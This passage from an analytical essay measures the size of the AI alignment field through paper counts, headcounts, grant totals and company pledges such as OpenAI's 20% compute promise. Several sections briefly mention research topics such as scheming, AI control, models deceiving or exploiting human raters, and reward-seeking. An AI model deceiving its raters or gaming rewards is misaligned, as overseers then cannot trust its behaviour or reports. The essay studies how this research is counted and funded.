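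An update, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, put the total at about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312% and a share of AI research still at about 2%. The data now run to 2024. ETO's page on AI safety attributes 11,829 articles since 2019 to American organisations, 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly a tenth of AI research in the same years. If so, safety's share was between 2% and 3%.

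ETO's totals are so large partly because its database covers over 280 million articles of every kind, and partly because its definition is broad. ETO counts research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes handling noisy data, explaining decisions, removing bias and working well with people.

ETO's definition of AI safety research ordinarily excludes research agendas and makes papers on public policy less likely to qualify. It would therefore probably include a method for classifying blurred photographs but not the research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. ETO says it made the definition broad on purpose, and warns people with a narrower idea of safety that its figures may cover a different body of work.

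The definition was also hard to apply. ETO's *Documentation* reports that staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand and other researchers independently labelled 256 of them. The two sets of labels agreed only 75% of the time. ETO then trained a classifier, a program that sorts articles automatically. In tests, 73% of the articles it marked as safety were safety articles, and it found 80% of all the safety articles.

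These two errors nearly cancel out in the total. If the same rates held for all 30,000 articles, about 21,900 would belong and about 8,100 would not. Those 21,900 would be 80% of the true number, which would be about 27,500.

Some of the rules ETO used to train the classifier relied on publication dates. If these rules made the classifier more likely to label recent articles as safety research, estimates based on it would exaggerate the growth. ETO does not give enough detail to tell whether this happened.

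Growth of 315% in five years is about 33% a year, while the number of safety papers Silva and Oduro counted doubled each year. Part of the gap comes from the different periods. Silva and Oduro found as many safety papers in 2023 alone as in the previous three years combined, so most of the growth they measured came after ETO's first period had ended. The definitions also contribute to the gap. Robustness and explanation were already established subjects in 2017, so a field that includes them could not grow 38-fold in a few years, whereas work on aligning and attacking large language models could because hardly anyone had done it before.

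### Moving the boundary

Silva and Oduro assigned each safety paper one main topic, so readers can see how the total changes under a different definition of alignment research.

| What counts | Papers | Share of all 69,290 papers |
|---|---|---|
| All safety topics | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| All except interpretability (761 papers) | 1,421 | 2.1% |
| All except interpretability, red-teaming (422) and alignment training (398) | 601 | 0.9% |
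| Only AI control, scheming, dangerous capability evaluations and biological risk | 28 | 0.04% |

The figure for alignment research depends on which categories are counted. A count of only work on what models are trying to do might include alignment training, scalable oversight (113), agent foundations (37), scheming (14) and "model organisms" (3), which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Together these come to 565 papers, or 0.8%. But alignment training includes methods like RLHF, which some people don't regard as alignment research. Without alignment training, the total is 167 papers, or 0.2%.

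The boundary also changes the growth rate, and a narrower one can raise it. Interpretability and monitoring together made up 56% of safety papers in 2020 but 33% in 2025. Leaving both out reduces the total from 34 to 15 for 2020 and from 1,282 to about 865 for 2025, so the increase is 58-fold instead of 38-fold. A critic who thinks interpretability is ordinary science would therefore count fewer papers than Silva and Oduro do but find faster growth.

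Agent foundations hardly grew, from about six papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025, and its share of safety papers fell from 18% to 0.6%. Over the same period, research on attacking models, training them to behave and building safeguards around them rose from about six papers to about 770. People who think alignment mainly needs better theory could reasonably say that the work they care about has stood still at these conferences. However, the 2020 numbers are so small that classifying one or two papers differently would change the growth rates a good deal.

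The number of alignment-training papers depends heavily on how strictly the label is applied. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) tagged 503 of that conference's language-model papers, or 22%, as "alignment / RLHF / preference optimization". The classification of three conferences put only 457 papers under alignment training over eight years. The blog allowed several tags per paper and apparently applied this one regardless of whether a paper's purpose related to safety. Much of the difference probably comes from papers that use preference training to improve products.

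### What conference counts miss

A lot of alignment research never appears at a conference. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) drew on several kinds of source and found that different subfields communicated in different ways. It included 707 papers from a single archive of preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review). Silva and Oduro found only 160 safety papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2022. The 2022 study also covered earlier years and used its own definition, but the difference is large enough to suggest that conferences then published a small share of the field's research.

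Silva and Oduro also excluded workshops, journals, company reports, and the separate sections that some conferences have for new datasets and benchmarks. These omissions matter most for the topics with the smallest counts. Silva and Oduro found only 11 papers on dangerous capability evaluations in six years, but Anthropic publishes such tests with its new models, and METR's results mostly appear on its own website. They conclude that little safety research addresses catastrophic harm. Their evidence shows only that catastrophic harm is rarely the main topic of a paper at these conferences. A paper that uses interpretability to catch a scheming model, for instance, may count under interpretability.

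Databases also have gaps. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open index of research, so they collected these from the company's website. They also noticed that their data lacked the full InstructGPT paper, the best-known paper on RLHF, which had about 13,000 citations. A count with such gaps may still give a fair idea of trends, but it would be a poor basis for judging which institutions matter most.

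Companies can also do more research while publishing less. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that the institutions they studied published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was especially steep at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back results for competitive reasons. If safety teams do the same, the published record will understate their work. ETO warns that its figures exclude unpublished research and articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract.

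Most of the growth at conferences seems to come from researchers outside the older safety community, who took up the subject without help from the groups that founded it. In the classification of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a link to an organisation, training programme or funder on a list of those involved in AI safety, compared with 150 of 954 from 2026. The list was incomplete and the search probably missed about a tenth of the links, but these gaps do not appear to change the overall pattern.

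### Do more papers mean more progress?

The number of papers on almost any AI topic has risen because AI conferences have grown. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A topic that kept the same share of those papers would have had about ten times as many in 2024. Organisers have begun to limit submissions. For its 2027 conference, ICLR will allow each author at most 20, and newcomers only one.

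Using shares instead of totals corrects for this problem but not for changes in how authors describe their work. All these classifiers relied mainly on titles and abstracts, where authors explain why their research matters. As "safety" became more attractive to funders and employers, researchers had more reason to mention it. Some of the increase from 0.5% to 6.4% may therefore be work that would have appeared anyway under another name. One could check by removing the sentences about motivation from a sample of abstracts from 2020 and 2025, then classifying the abstracts again. If the measured growth shrank a lot, much of it would be a change in presentation.

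The methods are another reason for caution. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automatic measurements, such as benchmark scores, while about 1% involved studies of people and fewer than 1% used evidence from systems in use. Automatic measurements are often appropriate, especially for interpretability. But Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested mostly tracked general ability, so some reported gains in safety may only reflect more capable models.

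Citations show that other researchers notice safety papers, which is some evidence of value. ETO found that AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. But a flawed benchmark can collect thousands of citations from people who use it because everyone else does. It would be more informative to take a random sample of safety papers from 2023 and check how many of their main results other teams have reproduced and how many of their methods AI developers have adopted.

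## How many people and how much money go to alignment research?

Many alignment researchers work at companies or nonprofits and rarely publish at conferences, so counting people can capture work that counting papers misses. The usual figures come from Stephen McAleese (not the McAleese of the CriticGPT study). For 2022 he estimated 300 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, with two half-time workers counting as one. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) raised the estimates to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

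Both counts cover AI safety, not just alignment. McAleese's 2022 definition included work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI and excluded subjects like bias and self-driving car safety. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. If the number of technical staff has kept growing by 21% a year, the rate McAleese fitted to his data, it is now about 730 full-time equivalents.

### Who is on the list

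McAleese built the 2025 estimate from a list of about 70 technical organisations. He looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then guessed its number of FTEs. His guesses for the organisations still active add up to 604. The largest are 50 for the UK's AISI, 40 for Anthropic and 31 for METR. MATS, which trains new researchers, accounts for another 20.

McAleese's estimates for the big AI companies look surprisingly low. He puts Google DeepMind at 30 people, OpenAI at 15 and Meta at 5, so these three and Anthropic make up only 15% of the total. He counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and judged their size partly from their research agendas and papers. He acknowledged that this leaves out people who work on safety only some of the time. It also seems to leave out most of the engineers who apply methods like RLHF to products. One reader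 thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people.

Looser rules give much higher figures for the companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate of safety staff at four AI companies, reportedly 373 people, or 3.4% of their staff. Other reports put OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200, which is 13 times McAleese's figure, and xAI's at two or three. OpenAI may have hired more people between the two counts, but most of the gap probably comes from what counts as a safety job. The term can cover policy staff and people who deal with abusive users, as well as alignment researchers.

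McAleese counted university researchers group by group and got about 130 FTEs. His list has 10 for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a reader who works there put the number at 18. The same reader objected that many academics work on safety without calling it that, and that several Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed that he had really counted the staff of AI safety organisations. A researcher who splits the week evenly between new alignment methods and ordinary benchmarks would usually not be counted, even as half an FTE.

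Some corrections would lower the count. The non-technical list has 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which also works on ethics and the humanities. Someone at the centre guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant, which would reduce the figure to about six FTEs.

The technical list is probably too short. A reader noticed that McAleese's revision had raised his figures for past years, and calculated that the true total for 2025 might be 50–100% higher than his estimate, or about 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But part of the increase came from a change of method. McAleese originally assumed that each organisation grew steadily from one person, but he now uses its present size for every year since its founding. This puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, which he accepts is probably too many.

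### Growth in the disputed fields

The totals of 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025 don't cover the same kinds of people, so the field may not have doubled in three years. The 2022 total included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees, whom McAleese found mainly by checking who posted on a research forum. The 2025 list has very few such people, but it includes older organisations that the first count missed. The organisations on it that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs, at the sizes McAleese gives them. Growth from 386 to 604 would be only 56%, though this ignores any hiring by the older organisations.

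Much of the growth was also in fields whose status is in dispute. Organisations founded since the start of 2023 have 243 technical FTEs, and 165 of these are at organisations that McAleese classifies under interpretability or evaluations. Someone who excludes both from alignment research will get a smaller total and probably much slower growth:

| What counts, using the categories in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | FTEs in 2025 |
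|---|---|
| Technical and non-technical AI safety | About 1,100 |
| Technical AI safety | 604 |
| The same without interpretability organisations (122) | 482 |
| The same without interpretability or evaluation organisations (100) | 382 |
| Agent foundations only | 8 |

The smaller totals are rough because McAleese assigns each organisation to only one category. He puts all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability, although Anthropic has a separate alignment team. He puts Apollo Research under evaluations, although it helped test whether o3 was seeking reward. Removing these two categories therefore removes some work that nearly everyone would call alignment research.

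### An estimate in the thousands

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, gives a higher estimate. Its article *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* puts the number of people working on major risks from AI at a few thousand. 80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 may be an undercount because that figure includes only organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety. Its broader article, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, gives a similar estimate for people focused on the most important risks from AGI.

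The higher figure is meant to include people wherever they work. It also seems to cover more subjects, since the risks that 80,000 Hours describes include small groups using AI to seize power, AI-assisted biological weapons, and mistreating AI systems whose welfare might matter. An expert on preventing biological attacks could therefore count without doing any alignment research. 80,000 Hours says not everyone in the higher figure focuses on AI systems that seek power, the risk most closely connected to alignment.

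So a few thousand people working on AI risk is compatible with several hundred working on technical safety. But 80,000 Hours gives no list or calculation, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from counting more subjects and how much from people missing from McAleese's list. To show how neglected the problem is, 80,000 Hours compares the field with one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, which has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The field looks small beside it even on the higher estimate, although the charity's figure covers its entire staff.

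### Grants and company spending

The best recent funding figures cover grants. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made about $400 million of public grants in 2025 from two funds that support AI safety. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million. Together with grants from several smaller funders, the total was roughly $550 million.

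This figure counts some money twice, because some funders give to others, and it leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving does not publish, so it could be too high or too low. It also includes money for policy, advocacy and training, so it is an estimate of spending on AI safety as a whole rather than on alignment research alone.

Headcounts give a rough estimate of spending on technical research. If each researcher costs $300,000 to $600,000 a year, including overheads, McAleese's 604 technical FTEs would cost about $180 million to $360 million a year. Unlike the grant total, this range includes some company staff.

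The grant total leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. One estimate, made when Anthropic had about 164 employees, covered DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a start-up called Conjecture. It multiplied the likely size of each safety team by a typical salary and added roughly the same amount for other costs, which gave $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. If the reports about OpenAI are right, that is now far too low, because 200 people at $600,000 each would cost $120 million at OpenAI alone. The amount added for other costs was based on the accounts of two nonprofits, MIRI and Redwood Research, and probably includes too little for computing power.

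Whether post-training counts as alignment research could make a much larger difference. Suppose one company spends $1 billion a year on post-training, a figure invented for illustration. The company would outspend every grant-maker combined if all of that counted, but its contribution might be a few dozen salaries if none of it did.

Estimates for universities are even less certain. One estimate put academic spending from outside the main AI safety funders at between $220,000 and $64 million a year, depending mostly on whether it included academics outside the effective altruism community. Government and charitable funding can also overlap. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy.

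Grants may rise to about $1.8 billion in 2026, including roughly $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million through Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. These are projections, and the Longview figure is just double its apparent total for the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, as well as model safety. Spending on AI safety could therefore triple in a year while spending on alignment grows much less.

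### How many capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher?

In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared about 100 technical safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. McAleese thought the number of capabilities researchers was far lower, because he would count only those who advance the state of the art.

Ngo objects that such ratios count applications research, which is limited to narrow domains, as capabilities work. Employment statistics are unlikely to solve this problem. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* points out that existing measures of the AI workforce often group together a broad set of jobs that need different levels of skill.

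An invented example shows how much the categories matter. Suppose 100,000 people work in machine learning:

- 90,000 do applications research.
- 7,500 do capabilities research other than post-training.
- 2,000 do post-training.
- 150 do interpretability research.
- 350 do other alignment research.

The ratio then depends on who counts as what:

| Rule | Capabilities | Alignment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
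| Everyone outside the last group does capabilities research | 99,650 | 350 | 285 to 1 |
| Applications and interpretability count as neither | 9,500 | 350 | 27 to 1 |
| Interpretability counts as alignment | 9,500 | 500 | 19 to 1 |
| Half of post-training also counts as alignment | 8,500 | 1,500 | 6 to 1 |
| All of post-training counts as alignment | 7,500 | 2,500 | 3 to 1 |

The rows describe the same people doing the same jobs and differ only in what they count. Removing applications research has the largest effect, and Ngo's case for doing so is strong if the ratio is meant to show whether alignment is keeping up with progress towards AGI. The last row is much harder to defend, because a lot of post-training aims only to make models better at tasks like programming. But it would be wrong to exclude all post-training, since some of it is meant to make models honest. The third and fourth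 rows are probably the most reasonable, although real numbers could give quite different ratios.

If 3.4% of a company's staff work on safety, it has about 28 other employees for each safety worker. Those 28 include lawyers and salespeople, so the company has fewer than 28 capabilities researchers per safety worker.

### Which conclusions depend on the definition?

Alignment researchers are a small minority of people in machine learning by any reasonable definition. If Todd's figure of 100,000 people in machine learning is roughly right, a few thousand alignment researchers would be a few per cent of the total. Counting post-training staff as alignment researchers would not change this much, because the four companies in the reported tally had only about 11,000 employees of all kinds. Agent foundations is also tiny. Even if McAleese missed nine out of ten people in the field, it would have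 only about 80 full-time equivalents.

The claim that capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers by hundreds to one is doubtful, because it usually depends on counting applications research as capabilities work. The impression that most alignment research happens outside the big companies is also doubtful, because it depends on leaving out company staff who work on safety part-time or as part of post-training.

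It is unclear whether alignment research is falling further behind capabilities research. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* compared its estimate of 21% annual growth in technical safety staff with perhaps 30–40% for capabilities. But McAleese's model counts older organisations at their present size from the start, which overstates the field's early size and understates its later growth. Realistic numbers for the early years might show that technical safety staff grew about as fast as capabilities staff.

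## What does the label change in funding, hiring and company promises?

Funders' rules contain some of the clearest definitions of alignment research, because funders have to reject some proposals. Companies use the label more loosely in job titles and promises. They can call a job "safety" or a budget "alignment" without saying what wouldn't qualify.

### What two funders accept

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, in 2025. Its backers now include governments, charities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* invites work on how to design AI systems that do not attempt actions that endanger collective security. It also invites work on what researchers call AI control, which means stopping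 such actions even if a system attempts them.

By Christiano's definition, which excludes control from alignment, the fund covers more than its name suggests because it also supports control research. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund* reports that AISI's smaller Challenge Fund lists alignment and control as separate priorities, so AISI groups the two together in one fund and separates them in the other.

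In the same year, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) called for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. The title refers to "AI safety", but the request is mainly about the risk that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them", which is an alignment problem. A companion guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes the work accepted in each area.

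The table compares how the two funders treat the disputed kinds of work. The Alignment Project's column is an inference from its two questions.

| Work | Alignment Project | Open Philanthropy's technical call |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Fits if it aims to stop models attempting dangerous actions | Accepts studies of how models exploit human raters' mistakes |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Fit poorly unless they test a safeguard | Accepts tests of whether models could hide dangerous behaviour |
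| Interpretability | Fits if it helps to prevent dangerous actions | Accepts it in several areas, often with required comparisons |
| General reliability | Mostly does not fit | Excludes ordinary mistakes from its area on misbehaviour |

Open Philanthropy is the most explicit about reliability. It wanted to fund searches for inputs that make a model competently pursue a forbidden goal, not ones that make it hallucinate or misunderstand, because it expected incompetent failures to disappear as developers made their models more capable. This applies the argument that alignment researchers should leave aside problems others will solve anyway. In its guide, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that there is no "bright line" between the two kinds of failure, but suggested looking for actions that serve some goal over several steps or in several variations of a situation.

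Open Philanthropy warned that sufficiently capable systems could defeat RLHF by deceiving the people who rate them. It would therefore fund research on how models learn to exploit raters' mistakes, but not projects that merely show that a reward model can be fooled.

Seven of the 21 areas concern model transparency. Anyone applying interpretability to a practical task had to compare it with the best methods that do not look inside the model. But the funder also welcomed work on very small artificial networks, including studies of how models learn from examples in a prompt, which could be considered basic science. It suggested using interpretability, among other uses, to draw out a model's highest level of ability during evaluations. The funder noted in the guide that strong versions of this could be used to improve models after training, so it knowingly accepted some risk of helping capabilities.

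Open Philanthropy covered most capability evaluations in a separate *Request for Proposals*. It asked for tests tied to global catastrophes, and preferred tests of hacking to tests of general programming. It also offered to fund research on how much prompting, tools and further training raise a model's performance, work that developers would also find useful. When the call closed in April 2025, Open Philanthropy directed later applicants to its AI governance programme. This move may have been for administrative convenience, but it fits the view that these evaluations belong to safety and governance rather than alignment.

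### When a rule changes the experiment

Ngo feared that applicants would win money just by using the right phrases, and detailed rules make that harder. Suppose a university team wants money to stop a model from inventing legal citations. Open Philanthropy's rules would probably exclude the project as a study of ordinary mistakes. Adding a paragraph about superintelligence to the application would not make the experiment qualify.

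The team could instead ask whether the model can tell that a citation is false, and whether training with hurried raters makes it invent more of them. That would fit the area on exploiting human oversight. The rule would then have changed the research as well as its description, because the team would need a different experiment, with raters who miss some errors and a reliable record of which citations are real.

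The Alignment Project's two questions give applicants more freedom, which suits a fund that wants ideas from many disciplines. But its reviewers have to do more to identify projects that only sound relevant in the introduction.

### Why a safety title attracts applicants

Some people would refuse to make AI more capable but would gladly help align it. A company can recruit them by advertising an alignment job, even if the work also improves its products.

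In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) urges people worried about catastrophe to apply for alignment jobs at the leading AI companies. He says in a footnote that he has no clear answer to whether his arguments would equally justify taking a capabilities job. He considers frontier capabilities research "obviously bad" and the alignment of current models a borderline case. For someone who shares this view, whether to accept a post-training job could depend on whether post-training counts as alignment.

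A company's reputation for safety can also help it recruit for capabilities work. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI. He had joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety, according to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026). In October 2026, New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the interviews, says the former employees had known about the dangers and had even joined because of them.

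These are anecdotes from people who left. They suggest that safety concerns bring some people into AI companies, but they don't show how many, or how much the job title matters. A company could test the title's effect by advertising the same post-training job under two titles, one with "alignment" and one without, and comparing who applied and who accepted.

### Should people take these jobs?

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at the leading companies. Bengio (2026) argues that safety work there is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He concedes real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He also has an interest in the outcome, since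 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and says it needs people.

Some staff had already changed employers. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained the move to METR by saying that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

Halberstadt's main reply is that if a worried candidate declines an alignment job, the company will hire someone equally talented who does not care about extinction. That person will work on whatever helps the current model get released, whereas the worried candidate might choose research that could still matter for much more capable systems. He adds that employees have more influence than outsiders and can resign publicly if the company crosses a line. He recommends announcing such lines before starting the job.

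A commenter pointed out that easy replacement is also a reason not to take the job, because if someone just as good will do the work, the worried candidate can join an organisation like METR, which struggles to find suitable people. The commenter doubted that replacement was so easy, having seen alignment jobs go unfilled or go to weaker candidates. Halberstadt answered that his advice was for people who would otherwise take an ordinary software job, and that anyone with a more useful safety job should keep it.

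Suppose, for example, that the worried candidate would spend 70% of each year on research that could help with much more capable systems, and whoever would be hired instead would spend 30%. Taking the job then adds 0.4 person-years of such research a year, not 0.7. An ordinary software job would add none, while a job at an outside organisation that would otherwise stay empty would add 0.7, if the candidate could do that much equally useful work there.

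The best reply to the call to leave is *Against SURA*, by Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. It was published three weeks after Bengio's letter and criticises the idea that people, companies and countries should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" whatever their rivals do. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but thinks the world also needs a plan in case there isn't one. In that plan, companies that take alignment seriously keep a lead of perhaps two or six months over the rest. Shortly before AI becomes superintelligent, they stop and use the lead to do alignment research with help from very advanced AIs. This works only if those companies have good alignment teams, so mass resignations would weaken the backup plan.

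In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a global pause may not happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks people who resign and raise the alarm can make a pause more likely, and he expects reasonable versions of the strategy to help even with the backup plan. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects that the backup plan gives companies a reason to race. He argues that in practice it amounts to the same policy as openly seeking dominance, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build dangerous AI first.

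A strong alignment team could be extremely valuable in those last months if the leading company would really stop. If the company would keep going, the team might mainly have helped it to release products and recruit staff. Alexander makes a good case for working at a company that would stop, but applicants cannot identify such a company from a job title. They would have to rely partly on the company's promises.

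### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for alignment research in July 2023. It announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. OpenAI described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional to this.

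Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that its allocation never came close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Team members did not know how OpenAI would calculate the figure, which could have meant 5% a year or very little until the fourth year.

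In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the pledge as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. His wording replaced superintelligence alignment with safety in general, so it could cover much work on current products. But it was more demanding in one respect, because it did not limit the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

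That limit matters because AI companies' computing power grows fast. Suppose a company had secured 100 units when it made such a pledge, then used 2,000 over the next four years. It could fully meet the pledge by giving 20 units to alignment, or 1% of what it used.

### A third of research budgets

In "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" (2023), Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Their list of research problems included robustness, interpretability and evaluations, so they intended a broad definition. According to TechRadar's *'AI Godfather' sounds the alarm on autonomous AI*, Bengio has also said companies should invest as much in safety research as in improving performance.

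A broad definition makes such a target easier to meet without any change in what a company does. Here is an invented company's research spending, with computing power divided in the same proportions:

| Work | Share of research spending | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Research on aligning much more capable systems | 2% | 2% |
| Interpretability | 1% | 3% |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 3% | 6% |
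| Post-training to make products follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 15% | 21% |
| General reliability | 13% | 34% |
| Other capabilities research | 66% | 100% |

The company meets a 20% pledge if it counts everything down to post-training as alignment research, and the one-third target if it also counts reliability. Under the narrowest definition, it spends 2% on alignment research.

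A company could also reduce the total. If it moved half of its "other capabilities research" into a budget called product development, research spending would fall from 100 units to 67. The first four rows would then make up 31% instead of 21%, and the company would nearly meet the one-third target without counting reliability.

Broad targets can still be useful. Bengio and his co-signatories wanted more work on many kinds of harm, so a company that tripled its spending on robustness would be doing some of what they asked. But a broad target cannot guarantee any particular amount of work on what AI systems are trying to do.

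### What an auditor would need

To make such a promise auditable, a company would first have to define the total that the percentage refers to. It should state whether that total is money or computing power, whether it includes products as well as research, and whether it grows with the company. It should also set a figure for each year, so that it cannot leave the whole commitment to the final year.

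The company would then need rules for classifying projects, since a team called "alignment" can spend its time on product work. Post-training needs the most careful rule. Suppose a training run uses 80% of its computing power on programming tasks and 20% on tasks that reward a model for admitting failure. The company could count the 20% as alignment research if it had written down beforehand which alignment question those tasks addressed and what result would show that the method had failed. Without that condition, it could count any training that made the model more pleasant to use.

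A company's promise to spend on safety research needs a default label for doubtful cases. Westover and Sheffield prefer to count such cases as capabilities work, and that default would suit a spending promise too, although it would sometimes deny credit for useful safety work.

An outside auditor could then randomly sample large computing jobs from the company's records and compare each job's label with its written plan and results. The auditor would also need to see jobs not labelled as alignment, or the company could inflate alignment's share undetected by leaving capabilities work out of the total. Most of these records would have to stay confidential, but the company could publish a subtotal for each category so that readers could apply their own definitions.

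Even then, the audit would measure effort rather than progress. A company could use a fifth of its computing power on alignment experiments that produced no new knowledge, so independent researchers would have to judge the results separately.

### Have funders made alignment too much like machine learning?

Funders can also change what alignment research consists of by paying for some kinds more readily than others. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo writes that he, Open Philanthropy and other groups pushed alignment researchers hard to engage with mainstream machine learning, which he now considers a significant mistake.

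Ngo argues that the two fields used different concepts. Mainstream researchers thought of a goal as a reward function that somebody writes down, so even giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language was hard to describe in their terms. Alignment researchers spent a lot of effort translating their ideas and sometimes confused themselves by doing so. Ngo's example is "goal misgeneralization", a term for a model learning the wrong goal from its training. The term implies that there was one correct way to generalise from the training data, but Ngo thinks the real problem is that correct generalisation is not well defined. He believes most new concepts now come from people outside the organisations with most of the money and jobs.

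Open Philanthropy's 2025 call gives this complaint some support. Projects had to study language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them. The call set a high bar for conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it favoured topics its grant evaluators knew well.

But the call set a high bar for such work rather than excluding it, and it also asked for theory. One of its five groups of topics was about using general principles to predict how AIs will behave, as engineers do for nuclear power plants, and included theoretical work on when scheming is likely to arise. The Alignment Project goes further in this direction. Its questions run roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and UK AISI says it deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community underrates.

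One argument for engaging with machine learning is that it makes alignment research more rigorous. Ngo grants that mainstream researchers push alignment researchers to be more precise and to take account of existing work. Open Philanthropy's rule on interpretability also encouraged rigour by requiring applicants to test their methods against simpler ones. A comparison of this kind later helped change the minds of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Ngo praises some newer conceptual work that explains models in terms of "personas", but one commenter on his post dismissed it as unfalsifiable and thought that even typical safety work at AI companies did more good.

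Engagement also brought people into safety research. Open Philanthropy said it had seen many researchers switch to safety and do useful work, and it invited applications from people who had barely thought about the subject. This is the funder's own account of its success, but it is consistent with the growth in safety papers at machine-learning conferences.

It is harder to show that funders caused the change. Language models improved over the same years and gave researchers something to experiment on, so the field would probably have become more empirical anyway. Much of the growth in papers also came from people with no visible link to safety organisations. A better test would be whether applicants who narrowly won grants later worked on different kinds of problems from those who narrowly missed them.

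Funders and researchers also overlap, which could make a funder's preferences last. The training programme MATS offers a placement with Coefficient Giving's technical safety staff, where trainees may help to process proposals and write a section of a future call for proposals, with guidance from a mentor, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Writing a section usually involves a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts, so a trainee could bring in ideas that the funder had missed. But if those experts mostly come from projects that the funder already supports, its definition of alignment research is likely to stay much the same.
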